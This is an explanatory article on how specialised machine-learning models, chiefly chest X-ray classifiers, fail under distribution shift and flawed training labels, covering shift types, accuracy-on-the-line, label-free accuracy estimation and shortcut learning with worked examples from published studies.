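# How specialised AI models fail on unfamiliar inputs, and when training scores stop tracking the real task

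## What are distribution shift and a training proxy?

A specialised model is a machine-learning system that its developers train and judge on one narrow task. Examples include models that look for pneumonia on chest X-rays, forecast the weather, predict how a drug molecule sits in a protein, or play Go. On data like their training data, such models can match or beat human experts, but they also fail for two reasons that ordinary testing tends to miss. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The second is a bad training proxy. A proxy is the label, loss or score that developers use in place of what they actually want, usually because what they want is difficult or impossible to record. A model can predict its proxy very well and still perform poorly on the real task.

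Chest X-rays illustrate both problems well, since several hospitals have released large collections of them and radiologists have gone back to check the labels.

### How developers fit and test a model

Developers start with a set of examples, each a pair (x, y). For an X-ray model, x is the image and y is a label, 1 for pneumonia and 0 for no pneumonia. The model is a function with millions of adjustable numbers that turns x into a probability p of pneumonia. A loss function scores each prediction against its label. The usual choice for yes-or-no labels is cross-entropy, which is −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. A prediction of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 if the label is 1 and 2.30 if it is 0. Training adjusts the numbers to lower the average loss, using a few images at a time. The patient's condition affects training only through the label.

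Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained networks in this way. They had 158,323 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used 70% of the NIH and Mount Sinai patients for training, 10% for choosing settings and 20% for a held-out test. Testing on held-out patients reveals memorisation, because a network that had only memorised its training images would do badly on new people.

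A test set of this sort is in-distribution, meaning that its cases come from the same population as the training data. The test score estimates the average error over that population, but by itself it gives no information about performance at other hospitals, whose data are out-of-distribution. Developers who quote the score as a forecast of performance in the clinic are assuming that the clinic's cases come from the same population. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that this assumption often fails, and that the hospital may have no easy way to notice because images arrive in the clinic without labels.

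AUC is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a calibrated model gives a group of patients a 20% risk of a disease, about 20% of them have it. Calibration can change while AUC stays the same. For example, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (*Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, 2026) raised every raw score for a given finding by the same amount. This changed the stated probabilities but not the AUC, because the patients stayed in the same order.

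A model's score on held-out data from the collection it was trained on can reveal little about how it will perform on data from elsewhere. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven network designs on each of four public X-ray collections and tested every network on all four. Two designs trained on CheXpert, a collection from Stanford Hospital, had similar average AUCs on held-out Stanford images, 0.828 and 0.816. On PadChest, a collection from a Spanish hospital, the same two networks scored 0.590 and 0.880. Rafferty and Rajan used a single random seed, so some of that gap may be luck in training, but the Stanford test didn't reveal the gap, whatever its cause.

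Accuracy falls on outside data more often than it rises. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a review of 86 radiology algorithms in which 81% were less accurate on such data, nearly a quarter of them by at least 0.1 in AUC. A drop is not inevitable, though. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification* compared critical-care X-rays with those of American veterans seen as outpatients and found little sign of shift between the collections beyond a few labels, although performance varied considerably with the year of the study.

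### Covariate, label and concept shift

The population behind a set of examples is a joint distribution, P(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting a particular image together with a particular label. The standard theory assumes that training and test cases are independent draws from the same distribution. Distribution shift, as *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it, is the failure of that assumption. The joint distribution factors in two ways:

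P(x, y) = P(x) · P(y | x) = P(y) · P(x | y)

Here P(x) is the mix of images, P(y | x) is the chance of pneumonia given an image, P(y) is the prevalence of pneumonia, and P(x | y) is how images vary among patients with or without it. Researchers classify shifts by which of these factors changes.

**Covariate shift** changes P(x) and leaves P(y | x) alone. The Mount Sinai patients had a mean age of 63 and the NIH patients a mean age of 47, so a model trained on one group and used on the other receives a different mix of chest images, even if any given image would mean the same thing in both places. This can still do harm because the model only approximates P(y | x), and training made the approximation good where there were plenty of training images. Castro and colleagues note that a predictor can carry over directly if the training data cover the new population and the model is not too simple.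 There is no guarantee for kinds of variation missing from the training data.

**Label shift** changes P(y) but not P(x | y). In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of Mount Sinai images were labelled as pneumonia, against 1.2% at the NIH. Suppose that, at both hospitals, a certain shadow is ten times as likely to appear on an X-ray when the patient has pneumonia as when they don't. By Bayes' rule, a patient with the shadow has about an 84% chance of pneumonia at Mount Sinai's prevalence and about 11% at the NIH's. A model that keeps using the probabilities it learned at one hospital will therefore be badly calibrated at the other.

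Its AUC, however, should not change, because AUC depends only on how scores are spread within each class. This makes label shift the easiest of the three to repair in principle, since a developer who knows the new prevalence can rescale the odds. The stability of AUC also means that prevalence alone cannot explain why the AUC of Zech and colleagues' Mount Sinai model fell from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at the NIH. Calibration worsened far more. The slope of observed against predicted risk, ideally 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai model at the NIH and 10.4 for the NIH model at Mount Sinai.

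**Concept shift** changes P(y | x) because the meaning of the label has changed. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives the example of a patchy, hazy pattern in the lungs that radiologists might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. A change in diagnostic criteria has the same effect. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy except relabelling at least some of the data, since a model trained on the old definition has learned answers that are wrong under the new one.

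P(y | x) also changes under label shift, which is a common source of confusion. The difference is that label shift keeps the appearance of each class fixed. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) sets out all four quantities, taking for concept shift the case in which the mix of images stays put:

| Shift | P(x) | P(y) | P(x given y) | P(y given x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate | changes | may change | changes | same |
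| Label | changes | changes | same | changes |
| Concept | same | changes | changes | changes |

Real hospitals rarely differ in only one of these respects. Mount Sinai and the NIH differed in age, prevalence and labelling method. The NIH labelled its reports with hand-written language rules, while Zech and colleagues labelled Mount Sinai's with a statistical text classifier fitted to 405 reports. Some of the prevalence gap between 34.2% and 1.2% could therefore come from labelling. New scanners are also hard to classify. *CheXstray* (2022) counts equipment changes as covariate shift, while *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* puts scanner differences under a change in P(x | y). Castro and colleagues give them a separate name, acquisition shift, because a scanner changes the image but not the anatomy.

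*General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) continues a line of theoretical work in which the error on new data is at most the error on the source data plus a measure of the shift. An in-distribution test estimates only the source error, so even a perfect score leaves the size of the shift unknown. Because the sum is only an upper limit, a large shift may do no harm.

### From the intended task to the trained model

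Everything so far takes the label as the truth. Between what a hospital wants and what it gets there is in fact a chain:

intended task → recorded label → loss → trained model

The X-ray model's intended task is to find patients who have pneumonia, but the label measures this less directly than it seems to. A radiologist reads the image, often knowing the patient's history, and writes a report. Software then searches the report for words such as "pneumonia" and records a 1 or a 0. Every step can introduce errors. Rafferty and Rajan show a report that the software labelled as pneumonia even though it ends "No focal consolidation to suggest pneumonia".

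They also asked two radiologists to check the labels on 120 images from each of two collections. The radiologists agreed with 49% to 59% of the labels. Of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist objected, the original report supported the objection in 64, so most of those errors came from the software. These agreement rates are only a rough guide, because the sample held equal numbers of each finding, common or rare, and the radiologists disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the images. Even so, agreement was low for labels that much of the field treats as ground truth.

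Better software would only partly help. In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) had a radiologist, rather than software, label the summaries of 500 reports, and compared the results with radiologists' labels of the images themselves. Average agreement was between 0.31 and 0.43 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some of the disagreement came from the instructions, which told the report reader to leave a broad category blank after marking a more specific one. Some came from the purpose of reports. Doctors in intensive care X-ray the same patient repeatedly, and they do not keep writing down an enlarged heart that is already known. A report may also describe fluid as "decreased" because the writer has seen last week's image, when this week's alone would not justify the label. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019) concludes that labels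 from report text may never reflect the images accurately, however good the extraction. In *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017) argue that neither x nor y is measured perfectly in health data generally, and that a model can reproduce and even magnify the errors in them.

The training loss can be a poor proxy for the real task even when every label is right. Plain cross-entropy penalises a confident miss and an equally confident false alarm by the same amount, but a missed pneumonia may delay life-saving treatment, while a false alarm may lead to some needless antibiotics. The loss is also an average, so small groups of patients have little effect on it. People under 40 made up 6.3% of the PadChest images that Rafferty and Rajan used, and their best network on that dataset had an AUC of 0.682 for this group, compared with 0.966 for patients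 aged 40 to 64. Group size cannot fully explain these differences, because the over-65s made up 62.6% of the images and the network's AUC for them was only 0.824.

Many different functions can reach a low loss on the same examples, and training may produce one that uses a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not part of the intended task, such as a text marker that one hospital prints on its images.

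### Telling the two failures apart

A shift failure occurs when the model meets inputs that its training data did not cover, or inputs whose correct answers have changed. In a proxy failure, the model can be wrong even about familiar inputs, and its test score will not reveal the errors because the test uses the same proxy. A model that perfectly reproduced CheXpert's automatic labels would have an AUC of 1 on a test set with those labels, but on the images that the two radiologists checked, it would have agreed with each of them only about half the time.

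The two failures therefore need different checks and different remedies. Labelled data from another hospital can expose a shift failure, but it will not expose a proxy failure if that hospital made its labels in the same way. For example, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, a Boston collection, got their labels from the same software. Finding a bad proxy takes a separate measurement of the task itself, such as a radiologist's reading of the images or a laboratory test. Adding images from more hospitals can narrow a shift, but it does not correct labels that record the wrong thing. Training harder on such labels can make the problem worse. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking a goal once people optimise for it.

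A proxy can also match the task in the training data and diverge from it only after a distribution shift. *CheXstray* describes a model that predicts from chest X-rays which COVID patients will die. Suppose a hospital wanted to use it to measure how badly the disease had damaged patients' lungs. At the height of the pandemic, death might have been an adequate label for lung damage. As treatment improved, patients with the same damage survived more often, so the label came to reflect the quality of care as well as the severity of the damage.

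Pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, is another example. Doctors often treat it by putting a tube into the chest, which shows up on the X-ray. *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* found that the labels in the NIH collection did not account for clinically important differences within the pneumothorax class, and suggested that a model trained on them might learn little more than what chest tubes look like. Such a model would do well on a test set full of treated patients but fail on people who had just arrived in an emergency department with a collapsed lung and no tube, the patients a doctor would most want it to find.

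## Does a good test score predict performance on unfamiliar data?

Developers usually have plenty of labelled data from the setting where they built a model, but little or none from the settings where other people will use it. They would like to use test scores from the original setting to predict performance in the new ones. For many shifts between settings, the scores are a good guide to which of several models will perform best, but not to how well it will perform. For other shifts, including some that matter in medicine, the scores are no guide to either, and occasionally a model with a better score performs worse in the new setting.

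### Measuring a drop fairly

A drop in accuracy on new data can come from harder cases as well as from unfamiliarity. Suppose a network reads 90% of X-rays correctly at the hospital that supplied its training data and 80% at a second hospital. If the second hospital's patients are harder to diagnose, even a network trained there might score only 82%. Unfamiliarity would then account for 2 of the 10 points lost.

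A fair comparison therefore keeps the test data fixed and varies the training data. *WILDS* (2020), a widely used collection of datasets with real-world shifts, calls the ideal version "test-to-test". This means training one model on the old data and another on an equal amount of the new data, then testing both on the new data. One WILDS task is to find wheat heads in photographs of fields, training on European fields and testing on North American ones. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are hard to pick out whatever the model was trained on.

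None of the datasets in the collection had enough new data for the ideal comparison. Where they could, its compilers replaced part of the training set with examples from the new setting. A model trained on this mixture has to fit both settings, so it may do slightly worse than one trained only on the new setting, but if it does well on the new data, those data cannot be inherently too hard. The compilers settled for comparing old test data with new test data mainly where they expected the two to be equally difficult. They expected this in iWildCam, where models identify animals in photographs from automatic cameras, because they had assigned cameras to training or testing at random. A standard network had a macro F1 score (an average over species that penalises both misses and false identifications) of 47.0 on new photographs from familiar cameras and 31.0 on photographs from cameras it had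 never seen.

Drops of this size may not be typical, because the compilers chose datasets for their large drops and left out others in which a real shift did little harm.

An average can also hide a model's poor performance on a small group. If 95% of patients belong to one group, a model that is right for 95% of that group and half of the other patients still has an overall accuracy of almost 93%. For this reason, *WILDS* scores models on several tasks by how well they do on a group where they perform poorly. For models that estimate wealth from satellite images, it uses the lower of the results for urban and rural areas. For models that predict star ratings from Amazon reviews, it uses the 10th percentile of accuracy across reviewers.

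Worst-group scores can be hard to interpret. With 100 patients in a group, an accuracy near 50% is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way. The group may also be inherently harder to diagnose, but checking this would require a model trained mostly on that group, and there is rarely enough data to train one.

### How much accuracy models lose

A model's accuracy can drop even on new data meant to match the original test set. In the well-known study *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test sets of two standard image collections, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. They used the original sources and gave the labellers the original instructions. Every model they tested did worse on the new images, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on the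 new ImageNet test set, now known as ImageNetV2, and by 3 to 15 points on the new CIFAR-10 set. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

Sampling error could not explain this drop, since 10,000 images are enough to measure accuracy to within about a percentage point. A more worrying explanation, that researchers had spent a decade tuning their models to the old test images, did not fit the results well either. If it were right, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came out of the most tuning. But on CIFAR-10 the best model lost 2.9 points, while an approach that predated deep networks lost 12.5, and the ranking of the models barely changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that their images were slightly harder than the originals. They could recover the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidate images.

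The meaning of "harder" is less clear here. *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples* (2022) gave each image a confusion score and traced much of the accuracy loss on shifted test sets to a larger share of confusing images. But the score depends on which of the network's learned patterns appear in the image, so a confusing image may be unfamiliar rather than difficult. People do about equally well on the original and rebuilt CIFAR-10 test sets.

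*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) separated the two explanations by taking networks trained only on ImageNet and testing them on CIFAR-10 pictures. This meant that neither the old nor the rebuilt test set had the advantage of matching the training data. The gap between the two sets narrowed but did not close, so both explanations seem to be partly right.

Software that detects machine-written text is a current example, with much larger drops in performance. In *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to estimate the probability that a machine wrote a passage. One of their sources was MAGE, a collection of 437,000 texts from ten domains, such as news, product reviews and online debates, with machine text from 27 language models. They trained the model on nine domains, tested it on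 the tenth, and repeated this until each domain had been the unfamiliar one.

When its training data included all ten domains, the detector had an AUC of 0.982 and caught 80.1% of machine texts at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human ones. On unfamiliar domains, the average AUC fell only to 0.934, but the share of machine texts caught at the same false-alarm rate fell to 58.8%. In the worst domain, XSum, it was 27.4%.

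Even these figures overstate how well the detector would work in practice, because they assume that somebody has reset the threshold for each new domain using texts known to be human-written. A teacher or editor is more likely to take the stated probability at face value. The detector gave 3,019 of 5,000 human-written texts from unfamiliar domains (60.4%) at least a 95% probability of being machine-written. Nearly all of its confident errors were of this kind. AUC largely fails to reflect the problem because human texts still tended to score lower than machine texts from the same domain.

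Difficulty alone doesn't explain the lower scores on unfamiliar texts. In a related test, Shen and colleagues trained a detector to classify academic writing as human, machine or mixed authorship, then tested it on essays from an English-language exam. It classified 72.7% of the essays correctly. After some extra training on similar essays, it classified 91.5% correctly, close to its 93.7% on academic writing.

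Training on more data from other sources did not reliably help. Detectors trained on three pooled benchmarks and tested on the fourth ranged from almost no loss in performance to near failure. The AUC on unfamiliar peer reviews was 0.997, compared with 1.000 for a detector trained on peer reviews. On MAGE it was 0.610, compared with 0.982 for a detector trained on MAGE. On the academic benchmark, the best pooled detector reached 0.828, while one trained on 1,000 texts from a single other benchmark reached 0.920. That second detector would still have been useless in practice, because it caught only 4.2% of the machine-generated texts at a 1% false-alarm rate.

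### Accuracy on the line

In the ImageNet experiment, every model lost accuracy, but the old scores predicted the new ones almost perfectly. To test how general this pattern was, Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on familiar data against its accuracy on shifted data, rescaling both axes with the probit function. For many shifts, the points fell close to a straight line.

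The probit of an accuracy is the number of standard deviations at which a normal curve has that fraction of its area to the left. It is 0 for 50%, 1.28 for 90% and 1.64 for 95%. Stretching the scale in this way makes sense because going from 95% to 99% usually takes more improvement than going from 50% to 54%. The relationship, which the field calls accuracy-on-the-line, is then

probit(out-of-distribution accuracy) = a × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + b

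where a and b depend on the shift. Take a = 1 and b = −0.5. A model with 90% accuracy on familiar data has a probit of 1.28. Subtracting 0.5 gives 0.78, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 78%. A model with 95% on familiar data comes out at about 87%. The better model is still better, and it loses 8 points rather than 12.

A line relating models' scores on familiar data to their scores on unfamiliar data can fit closely. One such line explained 99.6% of the variation across 219 models on ImageNetV2, and another explained 98.4% across 162 models that classified satellite images from later years than their training data. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the line and rarely off it.

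The theoretical upper limits on error mentioned earlier had not predicted this, because under a large shift they allow almost any accuracy on the new data. Miller and colleagues offered a simple model in which a line does appear. Suppose there are two equally common classes, whose inputs form round Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ, each with spread σ. A linear classifier with a direction θ of length 1 then has a probit accuracy of θ·μ/σ. Now let the shift shrink or stretch the centre by a factor α, push it a distance β in a random direction Δ, and multiply the spread by γ. The new probit accuracy is

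(α/γ) × (old probit accuracy) + β(θ·Δ)/(γσ)

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to θ, so the last term is close to zero. That leaves a line with slope α/γ, which is the same for every classifier.

The derivation only partly explains the lines seen in real data. It produces a line with b near zero, but lines fitted to real data often have a clearly negative b. It also holds only if the direction of the shift is independent of what the classifiers have learned. A shift that removes a shortcut many of the models rely on would violate that assumption.

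The line also gives a standard for judging methods that are supposed to make models robust. A method may raise accuracy on shifted data just by making the model better in general, which more training data of the same kind would also do. Researchers therefore measure effective robustness, the amount by which a model's accuracy on shifted data exceeds what the line predicts from its accuracy on familiar data:

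effective robustness = out-of-distribution accuracy − Φ(a × probit(in-distribution accuracy) + b)

Here Φ converts a probit back into an accuracy. With the line above, a model that scores 90% on familiar data and 83% on shifted data has about 5 points of effective robustness. A model that scores 95% and 87% has almost none, though most users would still prefer it.

Training a network first on a large, varied collection such as ImageNet does not guarantee effective robustness. In experiments by Miller and colleagues, networks trained this way were more accurate on both familiar and shifted satellite images, but they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, they followed a different line. One possible reason is that networks learn from ImageNet to handle many camera angles, which helps with a new wildlife camera but not with satellite images, which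 are always taken from directly above.

The models on one of these plots generally share the same task-specific training data, so the plots are less useful to a developer choosing between training sets. *Neural Coherence* (2025) compared image models trained on different mixtures of five datasets and found no way to know in advance whether their validation accuracy would track their accuracy on the target data.

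### Estimating accuracy without labels

A developer needs a and b to use the line as a forecast, and measuring them directly takes labelled data from the new setting. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found in *Agreement-on-the-Line* that unlabelled data are sometimes enough. They measured how often two networks give the same answer, whether or not that answer is right. When the accuracies of a group of networks lie on a line, the agreement rates between pairs of them usually do too, with nearly the same slope and intercept.

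To use this method, a hospital could train several networks on the old data and count how often each pair agrees on old images and on new, unlabelled ones. Fitting a line through the probits of these agreement rates gives the slope a and intercept b. The hospital could then use the same line to convert a network's accuracy on labelled old images into its expected accuracy on new ones. For the satellite images, the agreement line had a slope of 0.954 and an intercept of −0.121, and the accuracy line had 0.952 and −0.163. For a network with 60% accuracy on familiar images, the agreement line gives a forecast of about 55% and the accuracy line gives 53%. On shifts of this kind, the method's average error was 2 points or less.

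Baek and colleagues also found that on shifts where accuracies did not form a tight line, agreement rates did not either. This gives a hospital a partial safeguard, since it could see from unlabelled images that it shouldn't trust the forecast. The matching slopes seem to be specific to neural networks. Random forests and other older methods also fall on the accuracy line, but their agreement rates follow a different line. Nobody had a good explanation for this when the paper came out.

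### When the better model does worse

Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from breast-cancer patients at several hospitals, is the standard exception. Miller and colleagues trained many networks to recognise tumour tissue and tested them on slides from a new hospital, where staining and imaging differed. Networks with 95% accuracy on familiar slides ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs did not remove the variation. Rafferty and Rajan's two X-ray networks similarly scored almost the same on Stanford images but very differently on Spanish ones.

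In Camelyon17, the score on familiar data is a poor guide to performance on unfamiliar data. Such a score can also be misleading, as Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Accuracy on the wrong line*. They used satellite images in which the region of the world was an unreliable clue to the type of object, and corrupted each training label with a probability of 50%. They then trained more than 400 networks. Among those that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, higher accuracy on familiar data went with lower accuracy on shifted data. The relationship was positive when the labels were clean, and positive but weaker when the labels were noisy and the networks stopped short of a perfect fit.

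Memorisation seems to be the cause. A network can fit a wrongly labelled image only by using some incidental detail of it, so a network that memorises many such images relies slightly on many irrelevant features. This may not reduce its accuracy on familiar data, but if a shift moves those features together in a harmful direction, the small effects add up. Sanyal and colleagues proved a version of this for linear classifiers. When the classifier gets an input right by a small margin, the chance that the shift makes it misclassify that input is at least 1 − e^(−Γ), where Γ grows with the number of irrelevant features in use. In simulations, more training data with noisy labels made the classifier better on familiar data but worse on shifted data.

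The result is relevant to medical datasets because wrong labels are common in them. It may not apply directly, though, because the experiment scrambled labels at random, while software that extracts labels from radiology reports tends to repeat the same mistakes.

The relationship can also be curved when the mix of groups changes. In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) trained 500 models on each of several datasets in which a majority group supplied, for example, 90% of the training examples and a minority group 10%. They then tested the models on equal numbers from both groups. In one dataset, most cats were indoors and most dogs outdoors, so the minority group consisted of outdoor cats and indoor dogs. A plot of majority accuracy against minority accuracy showed a crescent rather than a straight line, and the curve became more pronounced as the background became a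 stronger clue to the animal.

Suppose model A is right for 90% of the majority and 60% of the minority, and model B for 95% and 40%. On the training mix of nine to one, A scores 87% and B 89.5%. On an equal mix, A scores 75% and B 67.5%. A developer who had only the training-mix scores would choose B, even though A does better on the equal mix. Liang and colleagues found parts of the curve where gains for the majority consistently came with losses for the minority.

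They also found that estimates based on agreement are too high in these conditions. Two networks that both rely on the background will agree that an outdoor cat is a dog, and the method counts this agreement towards their expected accuracy.

The researchers in that work knew which groups to compare. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) looked for problem groups without that information. Their method, OODSelect, first records which shifted examples each of many models gets right. An optimiser then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their accuracy on familiar data.

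Their most striking result was for chest X-rays. They trained 1,800 networks on four public collections to detect whether an X-ray showed any abnormality, then tested them on a fifth collection, from Boston. The correlation between the networks' accuracy on familiar X-rays and their accuracy on all 71,433 Boston images was 0.86. On a subset containing 77% of the Boston images, it was −0.60. In other benchmarks, the largest subsets with a clearly negative correlation ranged from 6% of a set of drawings and photographs to about half of a collection of online comments.

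Anyone who searches through enough data for a negative correlation could find one by chance, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose the subset with one group of networks and computed the correlation with others. The correlation weakened but stayed negative when the two groups had entirely different architectures. Random subsets kept the positive correlation. The correlation was near zero on the images that most networks got wrong, so the method was not just collecting difficult cases. These checks make it unlikely that the pattern is an accident of particular networks, but showing that next year's patients would contain a similar subset would require a fresh sample of patients.

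The harm is also easy to overstate. The subset holds 77% of the images, so for each point of accuracy the better networks lose on it, they must gain more than 3.3 points on the other 23% to come out ahead overall, as they did. The losses may therefore be small for any one patient, even though they are consistent across networks. In MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best average model could be the worst one for 6 to 75% of new data. A correlation of −0.60 makes that possible but doesn't establish it. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in their preprint's summary that the usual positive correlation is often an artefact of averaging, but in the published summary they wrote only that it can be.

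It is only partly clear what the X-rays in the subset have in common. The subset differed from the full collection in patients' sex and race, and in how often pleural disease and medical devices appeared. Networks with better overall results did worse on patients with pleural conditions. The share of X-rays with no abnormality was almost identical, 39% against 38%, so a change in prevalence does not explain the result.

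These exceptions are a problem for any method that forecasts accuracy from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten such methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models. For each dataset, it scored how well each method ranked the models by accuracy, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0 is chance and −1 is exactly backwards. The table gives results for agreement and for thresholded confidence. Thresholded confidence sets a cut-off using labelled familiar data, then estimates accuracy as the share of new predictions whose stated confidence exceeds it.

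| Dataset | What changes | Agreement | Thresholded confidence | Methods (of 10) above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | artificial blur, noise and similar damage | 0.991 | 0.951 | 9 |
| ImageNetV2 | rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 0.993 | 5 |
| Satellite images | year and region | 0.859 | 0.964 | 4 |
| Camelyon17 | hospital | −0.637 | 0.296 | 2 |
| CheXpert | only women who are ill | −0.530 | 0.052 | 1 |
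| CelebA | only blond men | 0.162 | 0.392 | 0 |

Most of the methods work on artificially damaged images, which their inventors most often used to test them. The methods do badly on tissue slides from a new hospital and worse on groups that lack a shortcut the model has learned. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, nearly all the blond people in the training data are women, and models classify blond men as not blond with high confidence. A method that relies on the model's confidence therefore counts these errors as correct answers. Yu and colleagues tested this explanation by splitting another dataset into groups with no such shortcut, and the methods worked again.

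A hospital that chose networks by agreement would have tended to pick the worse ones on Camelyon17 and CheXpert. The check that Baek and colleagues proposed might have revealed the problem on Camelyon17, where agreement rates form no clear line. The check is less dependable when networks share a shortcut, because their agreement rates can then form a clear line even when their predictions are wrong.

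### Testing on more than one shift

Labelled data from outside the training distribution remove much of this uncertainty, but a good result on one outside test set may not carry over to the next. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on one dataset to decide whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets. On familiar sentence pairs, a fine-tuned OPT model with 30 billion parameters was right 96.1% of the time, and a similarly sized OLMo2 model 98.0%. Which model did better on unfamiliar pairs depended on the test. On SciTail, OPT scored 76.8% and OLMo2 60.7%, but on PAWS, where guessing would give 50%, OPT scored 49.7% and OLMo2 69.6%.

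Good models tend to do well on every test, which can make separate tests look more consistent than they are. To remove this effect, Boglioni and colleagues saved versions of each model throughout training, predicted each version's score on every outside test from its score on familiar data, and subtracted the prediction from the actual score. They then checked whether versions that scored higher than predicted on one outside test also did so on another. Sometimes they did, but sometimes they scored lower than predicted, and the same pair of tests could be positively correlated for one model and negatively correlated for another. Larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

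The researchers could not rule out that the models' original training data included some of the test sentences. They also studied only this one task, because few others have so many independent test sets. Most medical and scientific models have far fewer, and many developers report a single outside test.

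## Why does a model that passes its own test rely on the wrong features?

A test on familiar data measures how often a model is right, and a model can be right for reasons that don't hold elsewhere. Suppose a hospital X-rays its sickest patients in bed with a portable machine. A model can then predict pneumonia fairly well just by recognising that machine's images. It will also do well on held-out patients from the same hospital, because the sickest of them were X-rayed the same way. Its developers will probably notice the weakness only when they test it at a hospital with different X-ray practices.

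Sometimes training favours a feature like this because it predicts the label better than any visible sign of the disease. At other times it predicts the label only about as well, and whether the model uses it depends on chance or on how easy the feature is to learn.

### How networks learn shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many apparently unrelated failures of neural networks arise because the networks rely on shortcuts, rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions.

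In one toy example, researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network classified new pictures with this layout very well, but did no better than guessing on pictures without it, because it had learned position rather than shape. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Position, size and shape all gave the right answers there, so nothing in the training pictures showed that shape was the feature the researchers intended.

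A network's design and its loss function both affect which rule it learns. This network had a separate weight for every pixel, which made position easy to use. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole picture, and Geirhos and colleagues note that this design would have blocked the shortcut. Cross-entropy loss is already close to zero once a simple feature gives confident, correct answers, so learning a harder one reduces the loss very little.

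Ordinary photographs contain many shortcuts. Most photographs of cows show grass, so networks trained on them can fail to recognise a cow on a beach. A shortcut can also be a real property of the object, such as its texture. When researchers gave a picture of a cat the texture of elephant skin, standard networks classified it as an elephant, because texture had been enough to sort the training photographs.

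Removing an obvious shortcut may not help if other features carry the same information. Amazon's hiring tool learned to favor men from past decisions. Removing applicants' names didn't solve the problem, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

### When a hospital marker beats the disease

A simple calculation shows why training can favour a shortcut even when the model could use a real sign of disease. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are ill. A shadow on the X-ray is present in 85% of ill patients and absent in 85% of healthy ones, so it matches the label 85% of the time. A marker that the hospital prints on some images matches the label 95% of the time. Given the label, the two are independent, so patients with a misleading shadow are no more likely than others to have a misleading marker.

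By Bayes' rule, each feature shifts the log-odds of disease up or down by a fixed amount:

shadow: ln(0.85 / 0.15) = 1.73

marker: ln(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94

Because the features are independent given the label, the best classifier for this hospital adds their two contributions. The features conflict for 18.5% of patients. In those cases the classifier follows the marker, because its contribution is larger (2.94 versus 1.73), and this is correct 77% of the time. The best classifier therefore always makes the same prediction as the marker alone, and it is right for 95% of patients.

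At a second hospital, where the marker has nothing to do with the disease, the classifier's accuracy falls to 50%. A classifier that used only the shadow would score 85% at both hospitals, but a developer with data only from the first hospital would reject it for scoring 10 points lower there.

The marker-following classifier still gives the shadow some weight. It gives a patient with both features a 99% chance of disease and a patient with only the marker 77%, so its AUC at the second hospital would be about 0.68, even though its yes-or-no answers there are no better than chance. An AUC somewhat above 0.5 on outside data therefore doesn't show that a model's decisions are any better than guessing.

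More data from the first hospital would not help, because the marker really is more reliable than the shadow there. With a few dozen patients, the shadow might look more reliable by luck, but with a million, the marker would certainly look better.

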